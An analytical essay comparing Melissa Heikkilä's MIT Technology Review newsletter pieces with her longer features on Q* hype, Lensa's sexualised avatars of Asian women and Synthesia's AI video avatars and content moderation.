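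Her own judgements are clear in the longer copy, AIPressRoom's *Unpacking the hype around OpenAI’s rumored new Q\* model*. She calls the social media talk "excessive hype" and AGI a "much-hyped" concept. She writes that language models could do some mathematics, "but not very well or reliably". She grants that progress in mathematics might be a step towards more powerful systems, but says solving such problems "doesn't signal the birth of a superintelligence".

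Wenda Li, an AI lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, told Heikkilä that researchers lacked the algorithms, and even the right architectures, for AI to solve mathematical problems reliably. Deep learning and transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, were excellent at recognising patterns, but Li thought that this alone was probably not enough. Katie Collins, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, didn't think Q* would "immediately" lead to AGI or "scary situations", and said it mattered a great deal which mathematical problems an AI could solve.

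AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question about waves open since 1991, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and it is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The communities around Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day, as they set out in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

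Li's claim was a fair description of the systems of 2023, but within three years it had proved a poor guide to how far off reliable mathematics was. Heikkilä shares some of the blame, because she put the claim near the top of an article meant to calm people down and quoted nobody who expected faster progress. The rumour also had some basis, and the people at OpenAI who were excited about school mathematics were closer to the truth than the experts she rang. Reuters reported in July 2024 that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, from that work.

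She and Heaven made a similar misjudgement about Google's Gemini a fortnight later. In the December issue Heikkilä reported, correctly, that Gemini narrowly beat GPT-4 on 30 of 32 standard measures and did little that was new. She suggested that the industry might therefore have reached "peak AI hype", but added "At least for now", a qualification that proved necessary.

Heikkilä's refusal to believe in a breakthrough based on anonymous reports still looks right. Nobody outside OpenAI could examine Q*, and the company wouldn't talk about it. Her case for boring AI also holds up better than one might expect. A model can fail at a proof a thousand times and still be useful, because Lean can verify the attempt that works. No program can verify an intelligence report or a plan of attack in this way, and a commander may discover an error only after people have died. Progress in mathematical AI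 also doesn't help people who appear in deepfakes.

The proofs weaken the October 2023 essay more. It was easy to call superhuman AI "hypothetical" when the best public models made mistakes in arithmetic. A machine that can settle a question mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years isn't dangerous for that reason alone, and people may never lose control of it. But Heikkilä wanted governments to deal with the harms of existing systems first, and existing systems are now much more powerful than the ones she had in mind.

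## How the newsletter's voice differed from her features

Heikkilä wrote about her Lensa portraits twice. Her MIT Technology Review article, *The Viral AI avatar App Lensa Undressed Me* (2022), came out on 12 December, and the newsletter essay reached the website a day later. In both, she writes in the first person and reports that 16 of her 100 avatars were topless and another 14 showed her in skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. She also quotes the same two researchers, and some paragraphs are nearly identical, so her changes for newsletter readers are fairly easy to see.

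### Lensa in the article and in the essay

The article has better evidence that the app had a problem with Asian women in general. Heikkilä compared her avatars with her colleagues'. A white woman got a couple of nudes and some hints of cleavage, while a colleague with Chinese heritage got much the same "pornified" pictures as Heikkilä. Three women are a tiny sample, but without the comparison a reader can't tell whether the app treats Asian women differently or sexualises all women equally. The essay leaves out the colleague with Chinese heritage, which makes Heikkilä look more alone than she was, because "my colleagues and friends" all seem to have received flattering, recognisable pictures.

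The article also explains the cause in more detail. Both pieces say that Lensa used Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION-5B, a huge collection of images scraped from the web. But only the article mentions that searching this collection for "Asian" had brought up almost nothing but porn. The more often such images appear in the data, the more strongly the model associates them with the word. Heikkilä also cites Abeba Birhane, Vinay Uday Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe, who had analysed a similar data set and found racist stereotypes and explicit images of rape.

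The newsletter leaves out context needed to understand one research finding. Aylin Caliskan, who studies bias in AI at the University of Washington, examined CLIP, a system that learns to match images with descriptions and helps Stable Diffusion generate pictures. She found that CLIP associated women with sexual content and men with careers. The essay MIT Technology Review published quotes her but doesn't mention CLIP, so a finding about one system reads like a general remark about society.

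Heikkilä also ran her pictures through the app as a man, which was the nearest she came to a controlled experiment, since she changed the setting but kept the same face. According to the article, many of these avatars were more realistic and wore clothes, and several had the white coat of a chef or a doctor, but the app still produced some female nudes and sexualised poses. The essay describes only the good pictures, in which she has clothes on, looks assertive and can recognise herself.

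Leaving out the nudes makes Prisma Labs, the company behind Lensa, seem more in control of the pictures than Heikkilä's own test implied. The clothes suggest that the company had attached different prompts to men and women, which would have been its own choice. But the nudes suggest that the model's associations with Asian faces were strong enough to override the setting.

The newsletter also gives Prisma Labs less space to defend itself. In the article, a spokesperson tells Heikkilä that "sporadic sexualization" happens to people of all genders in different ways. The spokesperson adds that Stable Diffusion learned from unfiltered web data, so neither Prisma Labs nor Stability AI could "consciously apply any representation biases". Prisma Labs also says it has adjusted how certain words and images are connected to reduce bias, but gives no details. The newsletter reports only the claim about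 "sporadic sexualization", and Heikkilä answers, "But to me, that's not good enough." She adds that somebody "made the conscious decision" to highlight certain body parts.

She had no direct evidence of such a decision. Ryan Steed, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told her that someone has to choose the data and decide whether to reduce its biases, which is true but is weak evidence about Prisma Labs in particular. Her own article had better evidence. A Stability AI spokesperson had told her that the original model came with a safety filter that would have removed such pictures, and that Lensa didn't appear to have used it. If so, the company had either switched off a safeguard or failed to switch it on, and "not good enough" would understate the failure. Heikkilä left this out of the essay, although it would have helped her argument more there than in the article.

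*Avatars Gone Wild*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Lensa's terms of service disallowed nudes, a detail that neither of Heikkilä's pieces mentions. The rule apparently applied to customers but not to the images the software generated.

In her MIT Technology Review newsletter essay, Heikkilä instead explains why the pictures hurt. She writes that a man she once dated had only dated Asian women, that she has fought with men who think Asian women make great housewives, and that people have mixed her up with the other Asian person in the room. She calls the avatars "crushingly disappointing". This account improves her complaint. The main harm in the article is nudity, which a filter could remove. The essay adds that the app replaced her with a generic anime character, which would have been an insult even if the character were fully clothed.

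The essay also offers evidence that readers could check themselves. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face had built a public tool for exploring bias in Stable Diffusion, which showed the model depicting doctors and architects as white men, and hairdressers and maids as women. The tool didn't test Lensa, so readers couldn't use it to see what Prisma Labs had added.

The article is still not neutral. Its standfirst calls her avatars "cartoonishly pornified", and she writes of "Lensa's fetish for Asian women". She states as fact that the developers chose to put men in space suits while women got "cosmic G-strings and fairy wings". She is arguably more honest in the essay, where she at least marks her main verdict as an opinion with the words "to me".

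The story became simpler still when she told it aloud, as often happens with stories people retell. In a 2023 podcast interview, The Good Robot's *Why the Stories We Tell About AI Matter with Melissa Heikkilä*, she says that "all my images were highly sexualized", although her own count was 30 out of 100. She also says she "got great images" as a man, but doesn't mention the nudes. One of the hosts, Kerry McInerney, who is half Chinese too, gave some support to the original finding by saying that she had received anime characters and "a lot of cleavage".

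### The visit to Synthesia

The feature of 25 April 2024 is a much larger work than the Lensa article and about five times as long as the newsletter essay that accompanied it. It opens with Heikkilä late and worried about her clothes, "because what do you wear for the rest of eternity?" At Synthesia's studio, a stylist approves her outfit and a make-up artist tidies her hair. The dressing room is full of Polaroids of people the company has already cloned. She suggests to Tosin Oshinyemi, the head of production, that his job title could be "deepfake creation director", and he replies that the company prefers "synthetic media".

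The scene is funny, but it also introduces the feature's main question. Synthesia's preferred term implies that consent and good intentions make its videos different from deepfakes. Heikkilä wonders whether that difference means anything if the results look the same.

She then describes how the company made her avatar. She stood in front of a green screen and moved her head and then her eyes in circles so the system could learn her features. She said "All the boys ate a fish", a sentence that covers the mouth movements needed for vowels and consonants, and the crew filmed her standing in silence. She read a script for an imaginary YouTuber in neutral, encouraging, annoyed and excited tones. In some takes she held a metal pin between her fingers to test how well the system coped with hands. Finally, she recorded voice samples, including a statement that she agreed to have her voice cloned.

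A language model then helped the avatar react to the words in its script, and a diffusion model, the type of system behind most AI image generators, produced the pixels. Synthesia had previously used generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks work against each other, but these were laborious and unstable. To train the new system, the company had spent a year filming about 1,000 actors. David Barber, a machine-learning professor at University College London who was not involved in the project, explains that natural-looking avatars have been so hard to make because they depend on eyebrows, shoulders and many small muscles as well as the mouth.

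The feature has a long passage on safeguards with no counterpart in the newsletter. The full passage is in a copy of the feature with a Spanish headline, MIT Technology Review's *Una startup de inteligencia artificial hizo un deepfake hiperrealista*. Researchers had found pro-China misinformation made with Synthesia's avatars in 2023, and the company had since tightened its rules. Its moderation staff had grown from four people to a tenth of its 300 employees. Filters checked everything customers tried to make and sent doubtful scripts, such as those about cryptocurrency or sexual health, to a human. Only accredited news organisations could make videos about current affairs.

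Heikkilä tested this last rule by using the account of Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs, to try to make her avatar read news about European sanctions on Iran. The system flagged the account, and Voica texted her, "You got me in trouble!" This makes a good anecdote, but it was a weak test because she tried one harmless script on an executive's account. It showed that the filter could stop real news, but not whether it would stop a determined liar. The avatar did read out her article about deepfake nudes of Taylor Swift, which also sounds like current affairs, and she doesn't say why the system allowed that.

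Victor Riparbelli, the chief executive, "grumbles" that dropping the restrictions would be good for growth, but defends being "a little bit over-restrictive at the beginning". Claire Leibowicz of the non-profit Partnership on AI says she finds the company's efforts encouraging, though no such process is flawless. Leibowicz was probably not a complete outsider. Partnership on AI's case study *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation* describes Synthesia using the organisation's framework for synthetic media. The feature doesn't mention a connection.

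Heikkilä concluded that Synthesia's technology and moderation were imperfect but "significantly better than anything I have seen in the field". That judgement has held up. The Next Web (2026) reports that when the Belgian broadcaster RTBF investigated several AI video tools, Synthesia blocked non-consensual deepfakes, political propaganda, racist content and investment scams, while several rivals generated all of them. This was a much better test than hers because it covered the abuses people worry about and compared companies. Synthesia has also changed its system since her visit, and says in *Why we're partnering with Cinder* that it now gives users real-time feedback when a script might break its rules.

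The newsletter reduced all this to one argument, about people's lack of control over their data, and dropped the safeguards altogether.

Heikkilä also left some of the feature's doubts out of the newsletter. In the feature, she writes that it is "still unclear" whether anyone uses deepfakes for misinformation on a large scale or whether they change what people believe, and then describes the liar's dividend. She wrote the newsletter later the same month, using the same evidence. It repeats the paragraph on the liar's dividend word for word, but she replaces the uncertainty before it with a verdict, "We are not ready for what is coming."

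Heikkilä also described her avatar more favourably in the newsletter than in the feature. She told newsletter readers that it "looked and sounded just like me". In the feature, her partner texts that the voice sometimes sounds exactly like hers and sometimes like "a generic American". The avatar recites Hamlet's "To be or not to be" very matter-of-factly, and when Heikkilä asks for fury, it only sounds judgemental.

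The newsletter also left out a change in how Synthesia pays actors. The feature reports that the company used to pay them each time a customer used their avatar but now pays them an up-front fee. The newsletter mentions only the small up-front fee paid by Meta, its bad example. Synthesia still had better terms, but newsletter readers could not know that both companies paid up front.

### Chatty openings, verdicts and last lines

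MIT Technology Review said in its prize entry that it wanted its newsletters to feel like "your smart friend who likes to keep you up to date". Heikkilä's openings suit that description. The Synthesia issue starts, "Deepfakes are getting good. Like, really good." *Four trends that changed AI in 2023* (Heikkilä, 2023), the email of 18 December 2023, opens with a greeting and calls the year "one of the craziest years in AI in a long time".

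Heikkilä's features are chatty too. She writes "(phew)" when the stylist likes her clothes and "Jesus" when she sees how much she blinks. The newsletter differs more clearly in how she handles big questions. In the avatar feature she tends to ask them: whether anyone can make avatars safely, whether people want such realistic ones, whether consumers can fight harmful fakes on their own. In the newsletter she is more likely to give an answer, such as "not good enough" or "not ready". She makes sweeping statements in the feature as well, including a prediction of "an internet where everything is fake" even if the safeguards worked perfectly, but they come after several pages of reporting that readers can use to argue with her.

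The endings differ in a similar way. The Lensa article closes with Caliskan asking whether this is how people want to see women, and the Synthesia feature closes with a joke about the avatar saying something Heikkilä never would. In the newsletter, she speaks for herself and usually looks ahead. The Lensa essay ends with a "truly frightening thought", that today's biased pictures will train tomorrow's models, followed by "I for one hope we give these issues due time and consideration". She doesn't make clear who "we" are or what they should do. In the December 2023 email, she expresses hope near the top and gives a reason for it, citing "concrete tools and policies" for making the industry behave more responsibly.

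Heikkilä told The Good Robot that she keeps her language "super super simple", and that instead of writing that models hallucinate she would write that they "just make stuff up". She also said it "drives me absolutely mad" when journalists write about AI as if it were a person, because this gives companies free publicity. She does this herself, more memorably in her features than in these newsletter essays. She writes that Lensa has a "fetish", and that nobody else would notice an oddity in her accent, "But the AI did", referring to Synthesia's system. The Lensa line is unflattering to Prisma Labs, but the Synthesia line is the kind of publicity she objected to.

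The newsletter's short form worked best when Heikkilä wrote about herself. No spokesperson could dispute how she felt when she saw those avatars, and a reader learns more about the harm from her paragraph on dating and housewives than from the research on CLIP. In the newsletter she could also say plainly that a company's answer was inadequate, while in the article she only places the answer next to the evidence and leaves readers to draw the conclusion.

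The newsletter's voice worked less well when she wrote about what a system had done or what a company had decided. Both essays link to the longer pieces, which partly excuses the cuts, but someone who reads only the email doesn't know that anything is missing. The cuts hurt Prisma Labs and Synthesia by removing most of their replies, and they hurt Heikkilä too, because they also removed the unused safety filter. Lack of space only partly explains this, since she could have mentioned the filter and the nudes under the male setting in two sentences.
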